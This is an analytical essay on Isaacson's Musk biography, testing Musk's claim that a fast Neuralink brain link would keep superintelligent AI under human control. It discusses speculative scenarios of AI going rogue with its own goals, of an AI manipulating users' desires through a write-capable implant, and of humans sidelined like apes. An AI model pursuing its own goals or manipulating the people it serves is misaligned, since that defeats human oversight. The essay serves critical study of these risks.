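# Neuralink as a response to AI risk in Walter Isaacson's biography "Elon Musk"

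## What the biography says about Neuralink and AI danger

*Elon Musk* is Walter Isaacson's biography of the entrepreneur who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Isaacson, a former editor of TIME, had already written biographies of Steve Jobs and Albert Einstein. He spent two years at Musk's side, The Irish Times reported in *Elon Musk's biographer* (2023), before Simon & Schuster published the book on 12 September 2023. Isaacson told Apple News that he had set two rules at the outset, and Musk agreed to them. Isaacson would observe Musk more closely than any biographer had observed a subject, and Musk would not read the book in advance or have any control over it. So Musk did not edit the text, but Isaacson still relied on him to explain his own motives, and much of the material on Neuralink and AI consists of those explanations.

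Musk and eight scientists and engineers founded Neuralink in 2016 to build a brain–computer interface, a device that records or stimulates nerve-cell activity so that a brain and a computer can exchange signals. A robot inserts the device's threads, which are thin, flexible wires carrying electrodes, into the brain. Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* compares the robot to a sewing machine and says Musk's stated goal is a high-throughput connection to the brain, so that society can keep pace with AI. Throughput, like bandwidth, here means the amount of information a channel carries each second, measured in bits. Musk calls the end state human–AI symbiosis, in which people and AI are joined so closely that the AI works as part of the person.

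Isaacson describes Musk as worried about a superintelligence without alignment, the danger that symbiosis is supposed to address. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals people intend.

### Hassabis's warning and the quarrel with Page

Soon after the biography came out, Isaacson told the Economic Club of New York that Musk has three quests (space travel, sustainable energy and safe AI) and traced the third to Musk's childhood reading of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. In Isaacson's account, Musk's adult worry about AI starts with a conversation. That conversation opens Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an adaptation of the book's AI chapters that TIME printed six days before the book's publication.

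In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, a company trying to build computers that could learn to think like people. Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory, and in the canteen Musk told him he was building rockets for Mars because a colony there might preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or a general collapse ended civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and then decide to get rid of them. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, concluded that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

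A few weeks later Musk raised the subject with Larry Page of Google, a friend of more than ten years at whose house he often stayed, but Page was not persuaded. They argued about it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that AI systems without safeguards might make the human species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter. He said that if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, that would be the next stage of evolution, and that machine consciousness would be worth as much as any other kind. He accused Musk of favoring his own species. Musk accepted the charge and said, "I am pro-human."

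Hassabis had raised the factual question of whether machines might displace people. Page was willing to grant that they might, but disputed that this would be a loss. In his answer to Page, Musk commits himself to more than preventing a catastrophe. He wants human consciousness to continue, and would consider a future of flourishing machines without people a failure. An implant that keeps people inside the system addresses that wish in a way that a well-behaved but separate AI would not.

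Isaacson's extract describes several other remedies that Musk tried before Neuralink. He tried to raise money to stop Google from buying DeepMind but failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. He joined a safety council that Page had agreed to set up, but it met only once. In May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate AI and came away thinking that nothing would follow. Then he and Sam Altman, a software entrepreneur, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory that would publish its software for anyone to use. They reasoned that many competing AI systems would check one another, which would be safer than a few systems controlled by large corporations.

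### The passage in chapter 40

Isaacson then writes, in the TIME wording, that tying AI systems closely to people was "another way to assure AI safety". The systems should be "an extension of the will of individuals", not systems that could "go rogue and develop their own goals and intentions". He adds that this idea would become "one of the rationales for Neuralink", a company Musk had yet to found.

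The wording differs slightly in the book, where the sentence begins "One way to assure AI alignment", according to a reader's published notes, *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*, which transcribe the passage from chapter 40. In the magazine, the sentence follows the argument for many competing systems, so Neuralink looks like the second item on a list of safety measures. In the book, it follows a paragraph about alignment, in which Isaacson brings up HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asks what guardrails and kill switches people could put on AI and who should decide which human interests it serves. Tying AI to individuals then reads as a reply to both questions, since the person linked to an AI would be its guardrail and the AI would serve that person's interests.

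Isaacson does not quote Musk in either version. He introduces the idea with "Musk felt" and paraphrases in the sentences that follow. Isaacson does not explain how a link to a brain would stop an AI from forming its own goals, or say whether he finds the idea convincing. He dates Musk's belief to the OpenAI discussions of around 2015, before any device existed.

The words "one of" are a fairly large concession. If AI safety is one rationale among several, then the company's existence, funding and medical results are poor evidence for the safety idea, because the other rationales could account for all of them. A person who thinks the AI argument is hopeless can still have good reason to work at Neuralink or fund it. Likewise, an implant's commercial failure would not refute the AI argument.

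### Where Neuralink sits in the book

Isaacson arranges the biography in 95 short chapters, most of them dated and many labeled with the company they concern. Four matter here.

| Chapter | Title | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI, 2012–2015 | 239–244 |
| 65 | Neuralink: 2017–2020 | 398–403 |
| 89 | Miracles: Neuralink, November 2022 | 561–564 |
| 94 | AI for Humans: X.AI, 2023 | 599–606 |

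The two Neuralink chapters take up ten of the text's roughly 616 pages, or less than 2 percent. The safety rationale appears in chapter 40, as an aside in the story of OpenAI. The device is introduced more than 150 pages later, in the first chapter about the company, which falls between a chapter on Tesla's humanoid robot and one on Tesla's decision to drop radar from its cars.

Chapter 65 opens with the history of how people and computers communicate, according to an unsigned chapter-by-chapter outline also titled *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*. That history begins with J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" and continues through early video games and the Macintosh's graphical screen to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The outline presents Neuralink as the next step, prompted by Musk's impatience with how slowly people and machines exchange information. It then gives the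 company two aims: to help people with neurological illnesses such as ALS, a disease that progressively paralyzes the body, and, more broadly, to protect humanity from malevolent AI.

According to the same chapter, Musk took inspiration from the "neural lace" in the novelist Iain M. Banks's Culture books. *The Daily Critic's notebook* describes the lace as an interface that doctors implant in the young and that grows into and around the brain. It lets people communicate with the very advanced AIs that run society in Banks's stories. The lace is an odd model for the idea in chapter 40, because it gives people access to a superintelligence without making it an extension of anyone's will. Banks's citizens have an excellent connection to their machines, but the machines still govern and have purposes of their own, though they happen to be kind.

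The nearest thing to a statement by Musk himself comes from a public presentation in November 2022, the subject of chapter 89. In the transcribed passages, he says his "prime motivation" is a general-purpose device that would carry signals into and out of the brain and connect with "every aspect" of it. Isaacson adds the connection to safety in his own voice, writing that such a device would join human and machine and so guard against AI "running amok". Musk's next remark concerns a different problem. He asks how people can make sure that they "get to go along with the ride" even if AI is benevolent, which is a fear of being left behind by an AI that has done nothing wrong. Isaacson's gloss combines the two fears, although a device could conceivably help with one but not the other.

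"Prime motivation" also seems to conflict with "one of the rationales". The fairest reading is probably that Musk primarily wants the general-purpose link, and that protection from AI is one benefit he hopes it will bring, along with the treatments for paralysis and blindness he presented at the same event.

### Neuralink as a rival AI project

Isaacson's extract also contains a second account of Neuralink's purpose. In 2018 Musk tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI's team refused, Musk broke with them, and he "decided to forge ahead with building rival AI teams" for a range of related projects. Isaacson lists Neuralink first, then Optimus, a humanoid robot, and Dojo, a Tesla supercomputer for training AI on video. Musk would eventually tie these together with his new company xAI in pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of things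 people can.

The break cannot have led to Neuralink's founding, because Neuralink was already about two years old. The abridgement may have introduced this error. In the transcription of chapter 40, Musk responds to the break by building a single rival team to work on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and that sentence does not mention Neuralink. The chapter outline ends its summary of chapter 40 by grouping Neuralink with Optimus, Dojo and xAI, but it attributes them to Musk's interest in AI generally. An editor shortening the chapter could easily have joined the two passages.

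The grouping seems to be Isaacson's, though, and it changes the company's role. In the first account, Neuralink is a way to restrain AI by keeping it attached to people. In the second, it is one of the parts Musk hopes to combine into a general AI before, or at least alongside, Google and OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible if a powerful AI is safer in Musk's hands, or if whoever builds the AI will also build the link, but Isaacson doesn't state either assumption.

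### The conversation of March 2023

In March 2023 Musk texted Isaacson that he had important things to discuss and could only do so in person. They met by the pool at the Austin home of Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive and the mother of two of Musk's children, and left their phones indoors. Musk asked, "What can be done to make AI safe?" and said he kept wrestling with the question. He argued that human intelligence was leveling off because people were having too few children, while computer intelligence was growing exponentially and would at some point dwarf it.

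In the published extract, Musk does not mention the brain implant here, although it would have been natural to do so with one of Neuralink's executives sitting beside him. After a long silence, he asked himself what he should spend his time on, which Isaacson was about to ask him, and gave two answers. The first was to launch Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket: "Getting to Mars is now far more pressing." The second was to make AI safe, and "that's why I'm starting an AI company", which he would name xAI. Neuralink comes up only when Isaacson counts it among the six companies Musk would now be running.

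The omission is weak evidence. Musk was deciding how to spend his own time, and Neuralink already had people to run it, so he may have left it out because it needed less of his attention. His subsequent proposal for xAI is stronger evidence. He hoped for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would care about understanding the universe and would therefore probably want to preserve humanity, since "we are an interesting part of the universe". Such an AI would have a goal of its own, and people would survive because they happened to serve it. In chapter 40, by contrast, Musk had wanted AI to have no goals apart from those of the person it was tied to.

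## The argument that a faster link to the brain would make AI safer

Isaacson does not explain how an implant would make an AI an extension of a person's will, but Musk has done so in interviews. In June 2016, at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event, he said that people living beside a far more intelligent AI would be like house cats, and that the best remedy might be to give the brain an extra "AI layer". The next year he explained the idea at length to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*.

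Musk divides the mind into layers. The limbic system, an older part of the brain, produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex thinks and plans. In a 2018 television interview, covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that phones and computers already form a third, digital layer. People can reach this layer only by typing or talking, which he considers too slow. He told Urban that if the connection is too slow, the AI is "just going to go by itself", and that the more separate it is from people, the more likely it is to turn against them. A fast enough connection would make the AI feel like part of the person.

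Laid out in order, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
2. People send information to machines too slowly to stay involved in what such an AI does.
3. An implant can make that channel faster by several orders of magnitude.
4. People with a fast enough channel to an AI would keep control of it, or at least keep a useful place beside it.

The argument also depends on timing, because the link would come too late to serve Musk's purpose if superintelligence arrived long before healthy people could use it. Musk told Urban that he did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain–computer interface. He guessed that people without disabilities could use one in eight to ten years, which meant 2025 to 2027. In 2024 he was more cautious, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* that the company might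 consider healthy users once thousands of patients had used implants for years at minimal risk.

### Control, relevance and distribution

The fourth premise covers three different claims that Musk makes about what the link would achieve, sometimes within a few sentences of one another.

The argument is that a faster link would let a person's wishes govern the AI. Musk told Urban that with tight symbiosis the AI "wouldn't be 'other'" and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. Isaacson describes this idea in chapter 40.

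Musk worries that AI could make people irrelevant, like house cats, which may live well with their owners but have no say in the household. He told Urban that even this would be a good outcome. In a 2024 conversation with Fridman, he said that in the most benign scenario, an AI that communicates at terabits per second would get bored waiting for a person to produce a few words, and the exchange would be "like talking to a tree".

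The claim about distribution is political. Musk told Axios he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. In Urban's essay, Musk imagines billions of people, each joined to an AI, making decisions about the future together.

Any one of these could come true without the others. A dictator might have perfect control of an AI that nobody else could use. Free software could spread AI among billions of people without implants, roughly as OpenAI originally planned. People might remain useful to an AI they did not control, as advisers are to a king. Bandwidth bears most directly on relevance, and its connection to the other two needs a separate argument.

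Musk's recent statements put more emphasis on keeping humans relevant. In September 2026 he told the finance channel of China's state broadcaster that communication between people and AI would be too slow even if the AI were friendly and willing to serve, according to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site 每经网. He put the human peak at about 100 bits a second and said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines. The report is in Chinese, so his exact wording is uncertain. But if Musk assumes the AI is friendly, his argument is no longer about the rogue AI of the biography, and by "alignment" he seems to mean something closer to mutual understanding.

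### The speeds involved

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess much of what comes next from what came before. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at five letters and a space per word, produces 4 characters a second, or about 4 bits a second.

Musk gave Fridman a much lower figure, "less than one bit per second over the course of a day". He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. He treats a token as one bit, although a word usually carries several, but his conclusion can still hold. For a person who types for two hours:

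4 bits/s × 7,200 s ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 0.33 bits/s

Most of the drop from 4 to 0.33 comes from including the 22 hours when the person is not typing. An implant would not shorten those hours unless the person had more to tell the computer. The rate during use matters more than the daily average in judging whether an AI would lose patience with its user.

Musk expected implants to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits a second in the years after 2024, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) a second within five years. The table compares these speeds with the trillion bits a second of the terabit machine he imagines.

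| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send what the machine sends in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours' typing, averaged over a day | 0.33 | about 95,000 years |
| Typing at 40 words a minute | 4 | about 7,900 years |
| Human peak, by Musk's 2026 figure | 100 | about 320 years |
| Implant in Musk's 2024 forecast | 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days |

The megabit implant would be 250,000 times faster than typing and still a million times slower than the machine. Whether that helps depends on why slowness is dangerous. If an AI ignores anyone who cannot keep pace with it, it would still ignore a person who needs eleven days to match one second of its output. If the person only has to tell the AI what to do, a few words will often be enough, and the person can type them. Musk's argument needs cases where typing is too slow to direct an AI but a megabit is fast enough. There may well be some,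 such as supervising fast-moving work that involves thousands of choices, but he has not said where the threshold lies.

Urban raised this gap with Musk in 2017. Musk answered that a gain of several orders of magnitude "would make it better" and was a step in the right direction, though it would not solve every problem. That is a reasonable defense of an engineering project but a weaker defense of a measure against human extinction, because a partial link might leave the danger almost unchanged.

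### How much the brain has to send

At one bit per character, a megabit per second is about 170,000 words per second, the length of a long novel. Nobody composes text that fast, so the forecast makes sense only if people think far faster than they can put their thoughts into words.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that a faster link to the brain would not let people communicate with computers any faster. The two Caltech neuroscientists reviewed decades of measurements and put the throughput of human thought and behavior at about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. The measure counts only differences that matter to the task, so in typing it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. An expert typist at 120 words a minute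 manages about 10 bits a second, and a lecturer at 160 words a minute about 13.

Those figures might reflect slow fingers and tongues, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing 65 bits. A recent record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and then solved the cube in roughly 7 more. If the hands were the bottleneck, the inspection should have taken far less time than the turning. The cone cells of one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the rate must drop inside the brain.

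If this is right, Musk's second premise is true, because people are slow. His third is false, because an implant would not make them faster. Zheng and Meister call the belief that it would "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels capable of having them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They accept that AI will outdo people, and write that when machines run the roads, people should stay out of the way, as snails should avoid highways.

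Critics have objected that 10 bits a second is too low. Zheng and Meister's table includes 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, though even 50 is far below a megabit a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would greatly raise the total, but he found the case for conscious tasks nearly airtight.

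*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a longer reply. Angle wrote it for Paradromics, a rival implant maker with a commercial interest in fast devices. Describing the posture of just 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits a second. Angle adds that a device may need detailed recordings to extract a simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short license plate. These are good reasons to build fast implants for people who want to move a robotic arm or see again, but they do little to support Musk's argument. Angle largely concedes this, writing that an implant with complete access to a person's thoughts could send everything the person wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959.

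Musk answers that language compresses thought. He told Urban that he could picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need a great many words to describe it even approximately. On this view, a count of words misses most of what the speaker has in mind. Zheng and Meister would reply that the picture feels more detailed than it is. They suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them. Musk conceded to Fridman that compression may help people work out what matters, and that with a faster link they would probably become "far more verbose". If so, the link would carry more bits without much more meaning.

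Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves the question more open, because all the existing measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and so cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. Jiang expects real gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and decode signals more accurately, and then diminishing returns as the limit becomes how fast people can form and confirm their intentions. That seems the best reading of the evidence. An implant might be usefully faster than typing, but no experiment has shown that a person has a megabit of information per second to send.

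Even a person with a perfect implant might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, because faster communication is not the same as better understanding. The blogger mdserruya points out in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos and people have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains through similar channels. They differ in how their brains process it. Musk could answer that the person need not follow the reasoning, as long as the AI does the thinking and the person supplies the goals.

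### Whether a fast link would give people control

Musk told Fridman that people might serve an AI as a "source of will". He compared this to the brain, where the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system yet spends most of its effort trying to satisfy it. The comparison has some force because it offers a familiar case of a more intelligent system working for a simpler one.

But the cortex and the limbic system belong to one body and die together, whereas the AI in Urban's essay runs in the cloud and could outlast its user. Musk's main example is also less reassuring than he intends. He observes that people put enormous effort into sex, and that most sex is recreational. The cortex has learned to satisfy the urge while avoiding the reproduction that the urge evolved to bring about. An AI that served people in the same way might keep them pleased while neglecting everything else they cared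 about.

The comparison also doesn't explain why an AI would adopt a person's goals. A link can carry instructions, but whether the AI follows them depends on how its developers built and trained it. An AI with its own goals could even use a fast link to learn more about the person who was supposed to restrain it. In Musk's defense, part of alignment is a communication problem. Even a cooperative AI has to find out what people want, and richer signals could help it avoid misunderstandings, but Isaacson's passage is about AI that goes rogue.

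Speed also conflicts with control. Jiang notes that a speech implant has to distinguish words a person means to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. A system that acted on every signal would be quick, but it would carry out impulses its user might have rejected a moment later. Requiring confirmation would leave the user in control, but the system could then act only as fast as the user could decide.

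The danger grows if the link can write to the brain as well as read from it. Urban's essay describes an interface that can stimulate any part of the brain, and he warns that a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. A superintelligent AI at the other end of the link could do the same. If it could change what its user wanted, the two would agree perfectly, but the user would have lost control. Musk assured Urban that nobody could read a person's thoughts unless the person willed it, but that assurance doesn't cover writing to the brain.

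Urban himself replies that new technologies usually help more people than they harm, and that a large "brain security" industry would develop to fight the attackers. This may work against human criminals, but it is less convincing against an opponent far more intelligent than the defenders. A read-only implant would be safer and would still address Musk's main complaint, which is about output. But the AI's replies would still arrive through the eyes and ears, so it is hard to see how the AI would come to feel like part of the self.

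Musk himself now appears to doubt that people could have the final say over a superintelligence. He questions it in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese version of his October 2026 interview with Isaacson on the podcast The Builders. He rests his hopes instead on a curious, truth-seeking AI, as he did when he planned xAI. The site's summary compares how such an AI would treat people to how people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In 2018 Musk had warned Axios that people might end up like apes, confined to small corners of the world, and had proposed merging with machines as the way to avoid it.

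### Who would own the link

Spreading AI widely might be worthwhile even if no individual could fully control it. Musk told Urban that a world in which everyone came from Superman's home planet would be fine, while one Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. The same reasoning was behind OpenAI, and it assumes that defending against an attack is about as easy as making one. Yet in the Axios interview Musk warned that someone could already build a swarm of assassin drones for very little money. If a few attackers can do enormous damage, giving everyone more power makes the world more dangerous. Musk could fairly reply that a monopoly might be worse, since nobody could stop the person who held it, but a faster implant does not settle which danger is greater.

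The implant would also give the company behind it power over its users. Musk wants to keep large corporations from having exclusive control of intelligence, but a corporation would make the implant, maintain its software and possibly run the AI behind it. That company could raise its prices, change what the AI recommends or withdraw the service. People already depend on a few phone companies, but switching implants would require surgery. Zheng and Meister mention an earlier case in which the main companies behind one kind of retinal implant went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

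Open technical standards and a legal right to independent maintenance would reduce the risk, but they would give users less protection against quiet changes to the AI itself. The closer the link came to Musk's ideal, in which users experience the AI's thoughts as their own, the harder it would be for them to notice that the company had altered the AI.

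## How far the book tests the claim

A biographer can ask whether Musk believes his claim, whether his device works, and whether a working device would make AI less dangerous. Musk could be sincere about an implant that fails, and an implant that works for a paralyzed person could do nothing to stop a rogue AI. Isaacson collected a lot of evidence about Musk's sincerity and some about the device, but he offers little beyond Musk's own view on the danger from AI.

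### Musk's sincerity

Isaacson was at first skeptical of Musk's talk of missions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Walter Isaacson*, recorded when the book was new, he recalls Musk lecturing SpaceX engineers on why people had to reach Mars within their lifetimes. Isaacson wondered whether this was a pep talk or something people say on podcasts, but by "the 20th time" he believed it. He named safe AI as another of Musk's missions in the same answer, but the lecture that convinced him was about Mars.

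Musk repeated the claim to engineers who had heard it before, which is decent evidence that he believes it. His worry about AI also led him to put money into DeepMind and then OpenAI. But he could sincerely fear AI without being sure that an implant is the remedy, and the evidence on how much Neuralink mattered to him is mixed. Former employees told Kahn and Vanian (2022), in the Fortune investigation *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, that Musk at first visited once a week and later about twice a quarter, often for no more than a few hours. Isaacson told Fridman that Musk switched his attention from company to company every couple of hours, and his first example was how to implant the Neuralink chip. Both accounts may be right, since Isaacson began shadowing Musk only in 2021.

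Isaacson's strongest evidence that Musk's fear of AI is real comes from Altman, who had reason to be uncharitable. In early 2023, when Musk was attacking OpenAI for turning itself into a profit-making business, Altman told the technology journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk", but added, "I think he does really care", and said that Musk was very stressed about humanity's future. However, Altman was explaining the attacks on OpenAI, not Neuralink.

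Ben Tarnoff, reviewing the biography in The New York Review of Books (2024), finds Musk's sense of mission believable but thinks its urgency has more to do with preserving his own sanity than with saving humanity. He points to the depressive episodes Isaacson describes, including one in 2017 when a Tesla executive needed half an hour to get Musk off a conference-room floor. Schwartz, in *A Bullshit Genius*, an essay in The Drift, regards talk of AI overlords as marketing that distracts from how technology companies collect people's data and sell it back to them.

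Isaacson offers a subtler explanation than either. Describing a Tesla event at which Musk promised fully autonomous cars within a year, he writes that Musk mixed vision with hype and, even in private, did not clearly separate his real beliefs from "what he wanted to believe". A reader's published notes on the book quote the sentence. If Musk thinks about Neuralink in the same way, he is sincere, but his sincerity is little evidence that the implant will do what he hopes.

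### The single chip

Chapter 65 contains Isaacson's closest look at the hardware. Musk visits the Neuralink laboratory in Fremont, California, where engineers show him a design with four chips in different parts of the skull, wired to a router behind the ear. He says nothing for almost two minutes and then tells them he hates it. He wants a single device with no wires and no router. When the engineers try to explain why they need the router, he answers, "Delete, delete, delete." At SpaceX he has been removing connections from the Raptor rocket engine because each one is a place where something can fail, and he applies the same reasoning here.

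The engineers are baffled, then angry, then curious. A few weeks later they show Musk one chip that processes the data from all the threads and sends it to a computer by Bluetooth. They still have to fit a long-lasting battery and many threads into a very small case. Musk asks why the case has to be so small, and someone replies that this was one of the requirements. He questions the requirement, as he does at all his companies, and they conclude that a human skull has room for a larger chip.

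Isaacson writes that each of the four chips has about a thousand threads. The finished implant, which Neuralink calls the Link, has 64 threads with 16 electrodes on each, according to Kahn and Vanian, for a total of 1,024 electrodes. Isaacson probably confused threads with electrodes. The error doesn't affect the story, but a neuroscientist reading the chapter would likely have caught it.

The scene shows that Musk improved the product. Neuroscientists who doubted his larger promises admired the result. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science told Kahn and Vanian that the Link and the surgical robot were "damn impressive". The Link sits under the scalp with no cable through the skin, which makes it far easier to live with than the older Utah Array, a square of 100 needles wired to a box on top of the head.

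The scene does not show that the rest of Neuralink's problems can be solved the same way, though it invites that inference. Isaacson writes that no law of physics prevented a single device, which was true of the packaging. But more than a year and a half before the biography came out, Koch said in Fortune that Tesla and SpaceX faced problems of technology and infrastructure, while Neuralink's were "fundamental science problems". An engineer who has to shrink a router knows what the router does, but nobody knew how the brain represents most thoughts, and an impatient boss could not shorten the experiments needed to find out.

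Tim Hanson, a member of Neuralink's founding team who left in 2018, said that animal studies could take months or years while the engineers were under pressure to act in days or weeks, so they sometimes settled questions such as electrode design before the data arrived. Musk's interventions could look less inspired than they do in chapter 65. Musk once told a team not to use silver in the electrodes because it might be toxic, although they had planned to seal it inside a nontoxic polymer. By January 2022, only two of Musk's eight co-founders remained. Max Hodak, who had run the company day to day, had left the previous spring and implied that it was not his choice.

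### Pager plays Pong

The chapter's main experiment involves Pager, a macaque monkey. Neuralink's staff taught him to play the video game Pong with a joystick and rewarded him with a fruit smoothie when he scored well. While he played, the implant recorded which nerve cells fired when he moved the joystick in particular ways. The staff then disconnected the joystick, and the signals from his brain controlled the game. Neuralink posted a video of the experiment in April 2021, and Isaacson says six million people watched it within a year. He calls the experiment "a major step" toward a direct connection between brain and machine.

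Pager demonstrated decoding, in which a computer learns which patterns of nerve-cell activity accompany which movements and then infers the intended movement from the pattern alone. This is extremely valuable for someone who cannot move their hands, but the technique was fairly old. Kahn and Vanian point out that scientists had been teaching monkeys to play a Pong-like game through brain electrodes since at least 2002, and that other monkeys had gone on to control robotic arms, which is much harder. Miguel Nicolelis, whose Duke University laboratory had employed Hodak, was the first to perfect the Pong demonstration.

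The hardware was the new part. Paul Nuyujukian, who heads Stanford's brain–computer interface laboratory, reviewed the video and noted that Pager's two implants recorded 2,048 channels, more than 20 times as many as earlier systems, and processed the data on the chip itself. So "a major step" fairly describes Neuralink's engineering, but it exaggerates how much closer the experiment brought anyone to Musk's goal.

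A rough calculation shows that Pager's Pong game fell far short of that goal. A Pong player chooses between moving the paddle up, moving it down and leaving it still, and a choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If Pager made five such choices a second, he sent the computer no more than about 8 bits a second. Neuralink said that the Link transmits at a "megabit rate", but that figure describes the raw recordings from which software extracts the choice. Pager's game gives no reason to think that a brain can communicate at that rate.

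The experiment also didn't connect Pager to anything like the AI Musk fears. The decoder had no goals, and the game could only follow instructions. If anything, the experiment is an awkward model of symbiosis, because Pager had complete control of the paddle while the researchers chose the game, when he played it and the smoothie reward he played for. A superintelligence could treat a person with an implant in much the same way.

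### The November 2022 presentation

Chapter 89 follows Neuralink toward its public presentation on 30 November 2022. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Musk pressed the team to show that an implant could help paralyzed people use their limbs again, because he thought this would excite the public about the technology. The head engineer suggested adding hearing for deaf people and sight for blind people. These aims are worthwhile whatever the motive, but Isaacson's account makes clear that Musk chose the demonstrations partly for their effect on an audience.

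At the event Musk promised human trials within six months. Elsewhere in the book, Isaacson writes that Musk's unrealistic deadlines "usually do not pan out". *Elon Musk expects Neuralink's brain chip to begin human trials in 6 months* (Levy, 2022), published by Reuters the next day, reported his earlier targets for Neuralink. Musk had said in 2019 that he aimed for regulatory approval by the end of 2020, and in late 2021 that he hoped to start human trials in 2022. Synchron, a competitor, had already put its device in a patient in the United States in July 2022. Frustrated with Neuralink's pace, Musk had approached Synchron about a possible investment.

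Restoring sight matters more to the AI argument than anything else Musk promised that night, because it requires the implant to put information into the brain, whereas Pager's implants only took information out. Koch told Kahn and Vanian that electrically stimulating a small area can make a patient see shapes and colors or feel intense guilt, but that if the surgeon moves the probe a millimeter, the patient may feel nothing or something different. Nobody could explain why, or reliably deliver a chosen piece of information this way. Even if an implant restored sight, it would be far from an AI whose thoughts feel like one's own, since flashes of light are much simpler than ideas.

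Two other obstacles were already public. Tim Harris, who designed a leading probe for animal research, said that the interface Musk wanted might require hundreds of Links in each person. "How many holes can you insert and still feel?" he asked. Koch doubted that US regulators would ever approve implants for healthy people, because a company would have to prove that the mental benefit outweighed the risk of brain surgery. His doubt concerns a central requirement of the safety argument, that large numbers of healthy people have implants.

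An early 2022 headline on Fortune's *Neuralink* page reports that the company admitted killing eight monkeys in experiments. Although the deaths don't show whether symbiosis would work, they are relevant to whether Musk's habit of setting deadlines was harmless, since a rushed experiment can kill an animal and still produce poor data.

### Altman's doubt about Musk and AI safety

In the published extract, Altman comes closest to offering an expert's challenge to Musk. Isaacson writes that Altman felt Musk "had not drilled down enough into the complexity" of AI safety. Isaacson does not say which complexities Altman meant, and his next sentence turns to Musk's sincerity. Altman's doubt also concerns Musk's criticisms of OpenAI, so it is at most an indirect comment on Neuralink.

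Altman was not a neutral judge either. He ran the laboratory Musk was attacking, which gave him a reason to think Musk superficial, but according to Kahn and Vanian he had also invested in Neuralink, which gave him a reason to go easy on it. He is an entrepreneur, not a safety researcher, though by 2023 he had spent years running a company that employed safety researchers. Isaacson could have asked him the obvious follow-up question of whether he thought connecting people to AI would make it safer.

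The extract quotes no neuroscientist or AI safety researcher on symbiosis. Hassabis, the one AI scientist with a large part in it, describes the danger but gives no opinion on the remedy. The extract can't show what the whole book of more than 600 pages contains, but Tarnoff went through the list of 129 interviews at the back and found that they were mostly with friends, investors, executives and managers. Isaacson may have consulted a scientist or two, but he clearly did not rely mainly on outside experts.

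Even one safety researcher could have asked why an AI should obey a person merely because it can receive their instructions quickly. In 2017, Urban pressed Musk on the limits of the link's speed and got a candid answer. A similar exchange would make Chapter 40 considerably more useful.

Isaacson calls AI safety "one of the rationales" for Neuralink. Shortform's *Elon Musk’s AI Projects & Starship Take Us Into the Future*, a summary based on the biography, drops that qualification and says Musk created the company to keep AI aligned with human values. The summary also reports no argument against the idea, so a reader could easily take it for an accepted plan.

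### The reviewers and Isaacson's method

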